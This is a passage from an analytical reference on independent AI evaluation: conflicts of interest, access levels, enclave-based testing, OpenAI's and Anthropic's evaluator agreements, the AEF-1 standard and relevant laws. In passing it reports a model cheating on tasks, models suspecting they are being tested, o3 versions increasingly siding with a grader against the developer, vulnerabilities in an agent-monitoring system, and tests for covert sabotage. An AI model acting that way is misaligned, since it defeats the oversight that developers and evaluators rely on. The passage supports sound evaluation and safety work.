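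The organisations also share people. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and former chief operating officer, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. Lee Sharkey, whom Menlo Ventures listed among Goodfire's staff in 2025, co-founded Apollo Research. OpenAI's four assessors therefore include two pairs with personal links. If METR and Transluce agreed about a model, their agreement might be slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two organisations with no such history. These links are not evidence that OpenAI influences the assessors.

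In many cases, OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which OpenAI staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Some vetting is reasonable when outsiders will see secret code, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a known critic. Mother Jones has its own conflict of interest because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as it discloses at the end of the article.

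### Shared donors

Bak-Coleman's broader argument is about a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities. Those charities then pay for organisations that evaluate the same companies. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long funded work on the risks of advanced AI. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that paid for the inspection of oil companies.

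Bak-Coleman judges the evaluators by METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, under which staff should imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have materially less trust in the assessment. He thinks the answer may well be yes for much of the field. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, but he argues that public trust depends on the overall structure as well as on individual intentions.

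*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, an independent study, traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% themselves. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded the rest, and this funding was significantly more concentrated than expected by chance. Developers had funded some of the organisations that helped evaluate them. The study could include only ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be more.

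However, a shared donor is a more distant connection than a fee. To affect a result, the donor would have to want a particular finding, and the evaluator would have to know or guess what it was. The bias could also run in either direction. A donor with shares in Anthropic might like good news about Claude, while one who fears human extinction might like alarming news about every model. Donors may have more influence over which questions evaluators ask than over the results. If most donors care about loss of control and biological weapons, evaluators may neglect discrimination or bad medical advice, even if nobody distorts a score.

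The people involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first article by pointing him to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. METR says on its fundraising page that it does not accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading AI companies. This is apparently stricter than before, since Barnes had written that METR was open to donations from some employees, though not senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. As worded, the rule does not cover people who own shares in AI companies but don't work for them.

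Outsiders also can't assume they know about every tie. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information about its funding and its relationships with developers into six levels of confidentiality, the lowest of which is public. There may be good reasons for this, such as protecting a donor's privacy or an unannounced model, but it limits how far outsiders can apply METR's own test.

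### Who pays for the testing?

Each way of funding a tester avoids some of these conflicts and leaves others:

| Source of support | Examples | Main advantage | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' fees | Gray Swan, Irregular, part of FAR.AI's work | Income grows with demand for tests | A developer can hire somebody else next time |
| Free access and tokens | METR | The tester can use expensive models without being paid in cash | A developer can withdraw them |
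| Philanthropy | METR, Transluce | Developers need not be customers | Donors may have their own interests, and may stop giving |
| Venture capital | Goodfire, Gray Swan, Irregular, Apollo Research | The firm can grow before it has many customers | Investors want sales, or a buyer for the company |
| Government money | UK AISI, CAISSI | The tester doesn't need developers' money | Ministers or officials may have a stake in the outcome |

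METR is the clearest example of an evaluator that refuses payment from developers. It is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* confirms. Transluce builds its technology with philanthropic money so that it can "design it openly and in the public interest", according to its appeal *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*. It might still accept a developer's fee. OpenAI says that some of its outside assessors decline its offer of payment, but doesn't name them.

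Refusing the money makes it harder for evaluators to grow and recruit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropic support is too unpredictable and too small to sustain a larger field of evaluators. Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising limits its recruiting, especially as AI companies keep raising their pay. An evaluator with less money may therefore avoid one conflict of interest but worsen another, because its staff have more reason to want a job at a developer. Apollo Research instead took investors' money to meet demand for its tests.

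METR's position still seems better to me than one that depends on fees from developers, mainly because METR could lose any one developer's cooperation and continue to pay its staff. A commercial firm with many customers outside AI development could have the same freedom, but outsiders could tell only if it disclosed its revenue.

### Have conflicts changed any results?

The cases above are evidence of conflicts of interest, but none shows a tester altering a result to please a developer, an investor or a donor. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps who pays for tests, but that cannot show whether the same tests would have had different results with other funders. Bauer-Kahan's conversations come closest to evidence of bias, because some evaluators apparently admitted to being careful, but this evidence is second-hand and does not identify an affected finding.

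Some testers with ties to developers have still published awkward results. METR disclosed Sol's cheating although OpenAI gives it free access. Irregular, which does commercial work for developers, published an unflattering comparison of Astra with Sol that OpenAI left out of its own account. These examples don't show how often testers leave something out, because readers can't see the omissions.

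It can also be hard to tell which result a developer would prefer. In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That pace is worrying if safety work cannot keep up, but it might attract investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and that many of them matched his own. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check. Readers who know about the evaluator's job talks have no obvious way to tell whether those talks made the report more favourable, or even which findings would favour Anthropic.

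Medicine has better evidence because researchers can compare large numbers of similar studies. A Cochrane review that Bak-Coleman links to found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reach favourable conclusions more often than other studies. This is a good reason to take conflicts of interest in AI testing seriously, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in AI. The 75 system cards contain only about 166 evaluations that developers did not do themselves, and these cover different models, risks and methods. A comparison of published scores would also miss a tester who favours a developer by never running an unwelcome test.

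## What can outside testers see, and what may they publish?

A tester with no ties to a developer can still miss a serious problem if it sees too little of the model, and it may have no right to publish what it finds. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how much time they have. The paper is about capability evaluations, but most of it applies equally well to red teaming.

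### What each level of access reveals

With black-box access, a tester can send messages to a model and read its replies but can't look inside it. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on the tester's own data). White-box access gives the tester access to all of the model's internal calculations. Black-box access varies widely, so this table lists ordinary customers separately from testers with an unreleased model.

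| Access | What the tester gets | What an automated test can newly find |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product, with its safeguards and limits on use | Jailbreaks and prompt injections that work on the product |
| Black-box, before release | Unreleased versions, including some without safety training; filters that the tester can switch off; the model's written reasoning | Dangerous abilities that refusals would hide; signs that the model recognises a test |
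| Grey-box | The probabilities behind each word; fine-tuning; the filters' responses | Failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests; abilities that return after a little extra training; attacks that nearly get past a filter |
| White-box | All internal activity; the calculations that training uses; full access to the filters | Backdoors and other weaknesses that messages alone rarely expose; internal signs of deception or deliberate underperformance |

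If a released model gives a poor answer about growing a virus, a customer can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. A tester with black-box access before release can ask a version without safety training the same question. Reading the model's reasoning also helps, and is how Apollo Research learned that GPT-6 Astra often suspected it was being tested.

Grey-box access is especially useful for rare failures. Suppose a particular message gives the online shop's assistant a 1-in-10,000 chance of revealing its discount code. A tester would have to send the message about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the leak. With access to the model's probabilities, the tester could instead have the model score a reply containing the code, then multiply the probabilities of the reply's parts to calculate how likely it is. This covers only one exact wording, so it wouldn't replace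 ordinary attacks.

Safety training may hide an ability without removing it. Testers who can fine-tune the model on a little of their own data can bring the ability back and get a better idea of the worst the model could do. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves.

White-box access lets a tester run searches such as GCG directly on the model, or alter its internal activity and observe the effects. But when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried these methods on a closed model. The evidence for them comes from open models, so it's uncertain how much more testers would find with them in Claude or GPT. A tester doesn't necessarily need a copy of the weights, since the developer can keep them on its own servers and give the tester access through a special interface.

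Information about a model can also improve a test. Testers who know which dangerous subjects were in the training data can aim attacks at them, and testers who have the developer's own transcripts can check whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Developers sometimes offer much less. OpenAI once gave METR a formal assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but readers would have to trust OpenAI already to be reassured by it.

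Apollo wants outsiders to examine training itself, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. It worries that a model may start to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it, so that a test of the final version finds nothing. Apollo studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that had no safety training. In a scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the automatic grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. A test of either version alone would have missed the trend. The result comes from a single scenario, and Apollo had given the versions some extra training of its own, so it is better evidence that such trends can exist than that they are common.

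Apollo would also like to review how the developer responded to warning signs. If a developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, each correction may be sensible on its own, but together they could teach the model to conceal its intentions. An outsider could discover this only from the developer's records or staff.

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues include that minimum in all three of their proposed access levels. The lowest, AL1, combines black-box access with basic information. AL2 adds grey-box access and more detail, and AL3 adds white-box access and nearly everything the developer knows. Apollo had only three days with Astra, so its access did not meet even AL1, although Apollo could read the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues think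 developers could offer AL2 today.

### The case against wider access

Developers worry that outsiders could steal a model or leak its secrets. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held workshops on these risks with developers, evaluators and security specialists. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, turned the discussions into an "access–risk matrix", which rates how much each kind of access would help with each kind of harm. A high rating means that the harm would be much harder to cause without that access. These are some of the main ratings:

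| Access | Stealing the model | Copying the developer's methods | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending messages and reading replies | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
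| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Even the most basic access carries some risk of theft, because someone could send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the replies. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get, supported their project.

The matrix is a good guide to which precautions suit each kind of access, but a weaker argument against outside testing. It rates sending messages as high-risk for getting past safeguards, but red-teamers are there to get past safeguards, and every customer can already send messages to a released model. The stronger worry is that a criminal could steal a tester's password and reach a version of the model without safeguards, or the tester's archive of working jailbreaks, either of which would be very useful to them.

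There are few known cases of outside testers causing such harm. The closest case in RUSI's report is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the complete weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. The report's examples of theft and copying involve a former Google employee and a rival company that allegedly trained on OpenAI's outputs, neither of which was an evaluator. But hardly any evaluators have had enough access to steal a leading model, so the small number of known cases doesn't prove much.

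Leaks between rivals are harder to prevent. An evaluator who works inside several developers will learn which training methods succeed, and may pass this on without copying any files. Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and access only to what the job requires. These measures would help against theft, but they can't make evaluators forget what they have learned.

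Some security measures also make a test less independent. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review their patterns of questions, which would help to catch a thief but would also show the developer how it was being tested. The EU's rules let the Commission have such logs switched off. Testers also have material to protect, because a developer can read private test questions sent through its ordinary interface and could train its next model on them.

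### Keeping the model and the questions secret

In August 2026, Trask and colleagues described a possible way to test a model without showing the tester its weights or the developer the test questions. Their technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, which MINT Research summarises, puts the weights and the questions in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

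An enclave normally protects one user from the owner of the machine, but here it also has to protect two users from each other. The tester needs to know that the developer's code won't copy the questions, and the developer needs to know that the tester's code won't copy the weights. They can't check this by reading each other's code without exposing the trade secrets it contains.

The report proposes breaking each side's code into small pieces and blacking out the secret ones. A program then checks that the hidden pieces use only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. The hidden pieces therefore can't send the tester's questions out, so the tester can approve code it can't fully read. Once both sides have approved all the code, the hardware provides signed evidence that the enclave is running it. The weights and questions go in encrypted, the model answers inside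 the enclave, and the results go only to whoever the two sides named in advance.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tried this with Google on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. AVERI used unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. Only AVERI could decrypt the replies, which it graded before giving Google a confidential report. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions about harmful content. The pilot was a test of the method, and no scores were published, so readers can't use it to judge how safe Gemini is.

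AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection because rebuilding the whole model from open components was too much work. Google's services signed and checked the evidence about what the enclave was running, and outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published version. Even so, Google would have had to subvert its own security system to read the questions, whereas with an ordinary interface it could have read them in its logs.

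The computing overhead is small, less than 5% according to measurements by Nvidia, which makes the chips. Legal agreements and code review are a bigger burden. The pilot ran on a single chip, and nobody has yet shown that the method works across the many chips a leading model needs.

It's less clear how well the method suits red teaming. Both evaluations used prepared questions, but an attacker model that revises its attempts needs each reply before it can write the next message. Secrecy also makes repairs harder, because a developer that never sees an attack can't reproduce it. The method therefore seems most useful for tests that will be repeated on many models, where a leaked question would spoil future results.

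### What OpenAI has agreed to

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took a more traditional approach and brought testers into its offices. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one person to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could read internal code and documents, but OpenAI staff accompanied them and they had to use company devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the testers have not verified this.

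On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for longer assessments. The terms differ a lot:

| Tester | Scope | Duration | Contact with staff | Publication and redaction | Can it disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood (pilot) | The monitoring system as it stood on 21 July | 21 July to 11 August | Some technical staff | 61-page report for OpenAI; broad public summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information | No |
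| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | It can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Unclear | Unclear | Public findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Unclear |
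| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | As for METR, but nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Unclear |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training, to help OpenAI fix problems | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some of what it learns | Unclear |

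The last column matters because readers who don't know that something is missing will treat a report as complete. METR has often avoided this problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. The report states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but METR (2026) could tell readers whether it thought anything important was missing.

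The pilot's testers gave up that right. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they explained that the exercise was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public. This seems acceptable for a first attempt, since OpenAI got a detailed report and could fix the problems. The same arrangement would work poorly for an assessment meant to reassure the public.

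Apollo's terms are better in this respect, but they restrict how it can use conversations with OpenAI staff. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off an important monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, the terms that thezvi quotes allow Apollo to say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also means that the public could learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something without learning what it was.

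### Is this "employee-like access"?

In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Many researchers think the November agreements fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

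Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks or technical difficulty, or to protect intellectual property. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour across OpenAI's models, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

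Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired safety researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. He fears the dismissals will make other employees reluctant to talk to assessors. That could limit what assessors learn even from approved staff.

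OpenAI replies that it is sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims under review. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by ITPro, promises resources including source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, though each assessor gets only what it and OpenAI agree it needs.

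The critics are right about the wording of the promise, since employees don't normally need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. But the agreements are a substantial improvement on what most outside testers get. Four months is far longer than Apollo's three days with Astra. METR will also be able to study a training run, whereas its agreement for the Hugging Face investigation excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. Three researchers had only six days on site for that investigation, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents whose analysis was often unreliable.

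How much the missing access matters depends on what a tester is trying to find out. Testing whether a model will sabotage its monitor requires the model, the monitor and plenty of computing power, but probably not access to Slack. The tester would need those messages, and a way for worried employees to get in touch, to find out whether OpenAI ignored warnings about the monitor. None of the four assessments is mainly about whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, so the restrictions may limit this first phase less than they would a proper audit.

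### What Anthropic has agreed to

Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access before Altman did, but it does not appear to have published an agreement granting it. Its earlier arrangements were fairly restrictive. When a METR researcher spent time inside the company attacking its system for monitoring AI agents, Anthropic received a 26-page report, but only some of METR's staff could see even a redacted version, according to METR (2026). METR later published more detailed findings.

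METR's agreement to investigate the four hacking incidents seems more generous, since employees can give it confidential information. However, the initial eight weeks are only about half as long as Apollo's assessment of OpenAI. Testers who get access may still be unable to publish a full account. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's November study.

### Testing without a contract

Testers who use an ordinary customer account have no non-disclosure agreement and don't need the developer to approve their reports, but they must accept the developer's terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that these terms, and how developers enforce them, discourage public-interest research. Some researchers fear that a developer will suspend their accounts or sue them if they test its model or publish what they find.

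Automated testing makes a suspension more likely. The shop's test sent 1,813 attacks to one assistant, and a developer watching for misuse might reasonably mistake it for a criminal's work or an attempt to copy the model. A suspension halfway through would also ruin the measurement, because the remaining attacks would never reach the model.

Longpre and colleagues propose a "safe harbor" in which developers would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. Because a criminal can claim to be a researcher, universities or non-profits could vet applicants, which would also stop developers from approving only the researchers they like. But vetting takes time, and it could exclude talented amateurs such as Kameron Bettridge, the games-company engineer who writes jailbreaks in his spare time.

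Hurel and colleagues also recommend safe-harbour clauses and liability waivers for good-faith research, but they list them as terms of a contract between a developer and an evaluator, so a researcher with only a customer account wouldn't benefit. A developer's promise also wouldn't bind prosecutors or other companies. If a researcher's test agent broke into somebody else's website, as models did in the 2026 incidents, the website's owner could still sue.

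## Which laws and standards bind the testers?

Very few rules cover how a tester should do its job, though courts can hold a tester, like anyone else, liable for breaking into somebody else's website. Most of the laws and promises of 2026 apply to AI developers and affect testers mainly by creating work for them. The rules meant for testers are mostly voluntary, and testers wrote some of them.

For now, contracts with developers probably constrain testers more than laws and standards do. Anthropic, for example, can withhold an unreleased model from any tester that won't accept its conditions on sandboxes and internet access.

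### The testers' own standard

The testers' standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum promised a new standard, presumably AEF-1, for its public launch in San Diego (Transluce's invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*). METR's staff contributed to AEF-1, which METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists among the group's policy work. They also contributed to STREAM, a separate standard for what companies should report about their evaluations, which so far concentrates on chemical and biological weapons.

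AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and ends with a checklist. Its conditions apply to a particular evaluation, not to the evaluator in general. The company whose system is being tested must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator only has to disclose most other conflicts of interest, including shares that a competitor of the tested company owns in the evaluator, and staff who currently work for either company.

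The conditions on access and transparency are meant to show readers what an evaluator saw and what it had to leave out. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which comes with an AEF-1 checklist, provides this information. An ordinary system card usually provides much less information about an outside test.

The AI Evaluator Forum points to three early users: METR in that report, Transluce in an evaluation of how models respond to people with mental health problems, and the biosecurity group SecureBio in its principles for AI work. METR used the checklist again for its November assessment of Anthropic. Transluce founded the Forum and METR's staff helped write the standard, so two of the three were following rules they had helped create. Gray Swan and Irregular, which do much of the commercial red teaming, are not among the three.

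Evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, and no outside body appears to check the answers. An evaluator that gave a false answer would risk its reputation, but it couldn't lose a licence because evaluators don't need one.

### Does AEF-1 have the holes that its critic describes?

In his second article on evaluators' ties to the AI industry, from December 2026, Bak-Coleman uses an invented family to illustrate what AEF-1 misses. A man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation group. The group is funded by their father's charity, and the father was invited to invest in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

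He is right about the employment question, which covers only staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left a job or finished a consulting contract at OpenAI last week could truthfully answer no, as could someone expecting an offer from it. But AEF-1 also requires disclosure of "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which clearly include a pending job offer. METR disclosed its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic even though it answered no to the employment question. The gap is therefore more in the checklist than in the standard as a whole, but it matters because many readers will look only at the checklist. The Forum could close it by adding a question about job offers and work in the past few years.

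The criticism about competitors is stronger. AEF-1 has a condition that forbids control by the company under test but doesn't mention its rivals. If staff at Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns, evaluated Claude, OpenAI's ownership would not break this condition, although they would have to disclose it. Bak-Coleman compares this with the rules two American heart associations use for writing medical guidelines. Under those rules, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. AI evaluators could copy this quite easily, for instance by letting a specialist with a conflict of interest advise on a test but not score it or write the conclusions.

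The sister's shares and the father's charity are harder to judge. The general requirement might cover both, but only if the evaluator decided they were relevant, and people tend to judge their own conflicts of interest leniently. The same is true of donors who own shares in AI companies, and Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets these shares go undisclosed. A charity that funds an evaluator may not know what all its donors own, so a reasonable rule might cover only large donors and require the evaluator to report what it knows.

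Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access. This is probably his most serious criticism, because disclosure hardly helps. Nearly every evaluator wants the developer to invite it back, so the same disclosure would appear in nearly every report, and readers couldn't use it to judge which findings to doubt. The developer or the law would have to guarantee future access regardless of what the evaluator last reported.

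He is less convincing when he compares AEF-1's 19 pages with the one-page policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, because that policy covers only conflicts of interest, while AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. But he has a point about its sources. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and about a third are to its authors' own work, so it seems to have borrowed little from fields that have struggled with this problem for decades.

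### The letter on embedded evaluators

In an open letter published on 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum had already acknowledged that its five conditions for evaluators working inside AI developers were "not comprehensive". The letter came after the heads of several AI companies had called for evaluators to work this way. The Forum describes AEF-1 as one example of terms that could make such conditions standard.

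The letter fills one of the gaps in AEF-1, because the letter's ban on ownership covers every developer of frontier AI, including rivals of the company under test. The letter's ban on "other significant commercial business" would presumably still let Gray Swan charge a developer for red teaming, but Gray Swan might have to choose between that work and selling its filter to the same developer.

The condition on retaliation comes closest to addressing the worry about future access. It calls for protection against lawsuits and for funding that continues even if a company dislikes the findings. These protections would help an evaluator withstand a dispute, but they don't oblige the developer to invite the evaluator back, and a developer can always give another reason for choosing someone else.

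Under the remaining conditions, developers should admit several evaluators with different expertise and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. Evaluators should be able to publish, with only temporary redactions for reasons such as privacy, security and intellectual property, and to report directly to the company's board.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 meet some of these conditions, such as using several evaluators with different skills. But Apollo Research can speak only to staff OpenAI has approved, whereas the letter calls for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers may also count as other significant business, depending on how much of it is help with training rather than evaluation.

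Nobody has to follow the letter. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Meridian Labs, but all of them signed in a personal capacity, so the letter doesn't commit even their own organisations. Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can punish a plant's operator. An embedded evaluator at an AI company doesn't work for a regulator with that power, and the company can decline to renew the agreement.

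### State laws and the White House Accord

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers American proposals for outside assessment, including state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. It uses "third-party assessment" for any arrangement in which outsiders "assess, evaluate, audit, or verify" AI. A law that requires one of these does not necessarily require the others. For example, an auditor could check whether a company followed its own safety policy without attacking a model.

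Illinois' SB 315 requires AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The duty falls on the developer, so the law's effect on testers depends largely on who counts as independent. Goodfire could audit OpenAI, which has explored buying it, if an auditor only had to be a separate company. A stricter definition that barred auditors from having any other business with the developer would be better for public trust, but it might exclude many of the commercial firms that know these models best. Developers could then have very little choice, since there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world.

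The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency, which would publish information about them in a public registry and let people report misconduct. Auditors had to enrol only for audits that state law required, so a developer could still have hired an unregistered firm for voluntary red teaming. A registry makes it easier to identify auditors and check for complaints, but enrolment doesn't prove that an auditor can test models well.

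Another California bill, SB 813, was more ambitious as introduced in 2025. It would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The attorney general's power to choose certifiers, and to drop them later, would therefore have been very important.

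The White House Accord of September 2026 is a voluntary promise by the six companies that signed it. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, as NPR reported, and to hire "an independent external auditor or evaluator" by the end of 2026. An accounting firm that reads a company's policies could qualify, and so could METR or a red-teaming company, though they would learn very different things. Evaluators have no common rules, so a company that picks its own evaluator can largely negotiate the terms too.

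The wording of the EU's Code of Practice poses a similar problem. The Code calls for qualified independent evaluators, and the AI Office held a workshop on what qualifications they should have and how independent they should be. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop.

### Guidance that leaves out red teaming

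Government institutes have tried to agree on how to test models well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026, is aimed at third-party evaluators. It tells them to decide what a test is meant to measure before running it, inspect the questions by hand where possible, use the same scoring rules for every model, and record each change to the method and its effect on the results. It also recommends testing under conditions close to those in which people will use the model.

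However, the guidance does not cover most of the work described in this reference. It excludes red teaming and tests of safeguards, even when software runs them, as well as tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and instructions for building a new test. An evaluator could follow it perfectly and learn nothing about how to set up a sandbox, and poor sandbox setup was the main failure in the incidents of 2026. The Network refers readers to other sources for that, including a protocol from METR.

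The limits are understandable for a first document, since the institutes chose the tests that new evaluators are likely to run first. The Network's members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI. The UK has coordinated the Network since December 2025 (DSIT, 2025), but neither the UK nor the Network can make a private tester follow the advice.

Members have also published their own advice. Canada's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators document their metrics and datasets, specify the exact version and settings of the system they tested, and report uncertainty and possible errors. It also gives advice on withholding sensitive details. These recommendations would apply to red teaming with little change. In the online shop's test, the testers would publish the limit of 20 attempts per goal and explain how the judge worked, but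 might withhold the prompts that extracted the discount code.

AISI reports that France's institute advises evaluators with limited time to ask first which decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision. If no result could delay a release, a tester with three days may do better to look for weaknesses that the developer can still fix.

### Standards for laboratories, inspectors and certifiers

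Older industries check testers through accreditation, in which a national body such as the UK's UKAS examines an organisation and formally recognises that it is competent to do a particular kind of work. The main international standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory has to show that it is impartial, its staff are competent, its methods work and it has evaluated the uncertainty in its results. In the shop's test, attackers achieved 12 of 100 goals, so a laboratory would have to evaluate the uncertainty in that 12%. Chance alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 20%, and the laboratory would also have to allow for mistakes by the judge.

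ISO/IEC 17025 applies to organisations, and accreditation covers only the specific tests that an organisation has shown it can do. It doesn't cover a tool such as garak by itself. A laboratory that used garak would have to show that the tool was suitable for the test, and its accreditation would not cover other users of garak. A laboratory doesn't have to be a third party, so OpenAI's internal red team could in principle apply for accreditation.

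Under the standard, a laboratory can show fairly easily that it runs a fixed library of attacks the same way each time, but validating the work of a talented attacker who invents something new for each model is much harder. If customers insisted on accreditation, testers might rely more on fixed attacks, which Nasr and colleagues found poorly reveal whether a defence can withstand an attacker who adapts.

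ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, may suit expert red teaming better because inspection can rely on professional judgement. Its 2012 edition also has a strict category of independence, Type A, whose members can't design, make, supply, own or maintain the things they inspect. Goodfire could hardly meet this condition for OpenAI's models while it was helping to fix them during training. Gray Swan would have difficulty meeting it for a product that used Gray Swan's filter.

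ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages its AI, is less directly relevant to red teaming. A red-teaming firm could be certified for its own use of AI, and customers might easily mistake the certificate for evidence that the firm's tests are accurate. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. Formal rules for checkers are rare in AI, but these apply to checks of management systems rather than models.

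### Standards for the tests themselves

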